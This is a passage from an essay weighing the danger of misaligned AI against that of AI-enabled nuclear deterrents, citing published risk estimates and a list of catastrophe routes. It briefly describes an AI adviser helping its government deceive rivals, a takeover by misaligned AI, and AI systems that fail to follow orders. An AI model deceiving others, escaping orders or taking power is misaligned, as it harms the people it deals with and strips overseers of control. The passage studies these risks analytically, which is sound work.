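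An AI loyal to one government has no duty to be honest with other governments. If its government wants to bluff or conceal a weapon, a loyal adviser will help, probably very well. Verification needs an AI that both rivals can trust, which is harder to achieve than loyalty to either one. Building such an AI would take progress in alignment research as well as diplomacy.

### Published estimates of the two dangers

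Misaligned AI may be the larger danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war would. He counted both extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Participants estimated the risk by 2100 of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Ezra Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

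| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 10% | 0.1% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Specialists, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 12% | 8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity dead by 2100 | 2.1% | 4% |

Specialists and superforecasters both rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction. The specialists' estimates for the two dangers were much closer together for the death of a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe of that size. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' figures imply that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. This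 supports the objection that nuclear war would probably leave survivors. It also means that which danger looks bigger depends largely on whether the threshold is extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity.

Among the specialists, AI experts estimated the AI risk and nuclear experts the nuclear risk. Everyone answered before ChatGPT's release, when AI was far less capable and New START was still in force. A newer study by the same institute, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), used a lower threshold. The median nuclear expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance.

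None of these numbers isolates the deterrence route. A nuclear war that began with an AI's false alarm could count as a nuclear catastrophe, an AI catastrophe or both. An older survey comes a little closer because it asked AI researchers to divide the risk from AI among several scenarios. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* dates the survey to 2019 and reports that, going by medians, the researchers gave about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios. Half of that went to "other", leaving about 20 percent for war and misuse together. The researchers' median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale that went up to 7.

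On this evidence, misaligned AI is more likely than war to cause extinction, but not clearly more likely to kill a large share of humanity. No published estimate is precise enough to show how much AI-enabled deterrents add to either risk.

### Dividing effort between alignment and arms control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five routes by which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm, and only one is a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a gradual accumulation of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a slow transfer of power to AI systems that each do what people ask. They argue that the routes rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. The list shows that solving alignment would leave several routes open, though it doesn't show how likely each one is.

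Even if misalignment is the larger risk, some effort may be better spent on other risks. Suppose that misaligned AI has a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe and AI-enabled deterrents have a 0.5 percent chance. A program that cut the risk from misalignment by a hundredth would remove 0.05 percentage points. An equally expensive program that cut the risk from deterrents by a tenth would remove the same amount. Cuts of a tenth might be possible where few people have worked on a problem and a handful of governments make all the decisions, though those governments may refuse to listen.

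Some work reduces both risks. Methods that keep AI agents within their orders and tests of how AI advisers behave under a deadline would help in a military network as much as in a company. But alignment research can't give a president more time to decide, or persuade a government to keep the power to cancel a launch. Those tasks fall to military officers, diplomats and arms-control specialists. Most of them would not otherwise be working on alignment, so the two efforts compete for money more than for people.

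Success in alignment could make limits on deterrents more urgent. One of the best arguments against an American Dead Hand is that nobody could trust the AI to follow orders. If researchers solve that problem, a government that wants certain retaliation will lose a strong reason not to build one, even though its satellites may still register sunlight as missiles.
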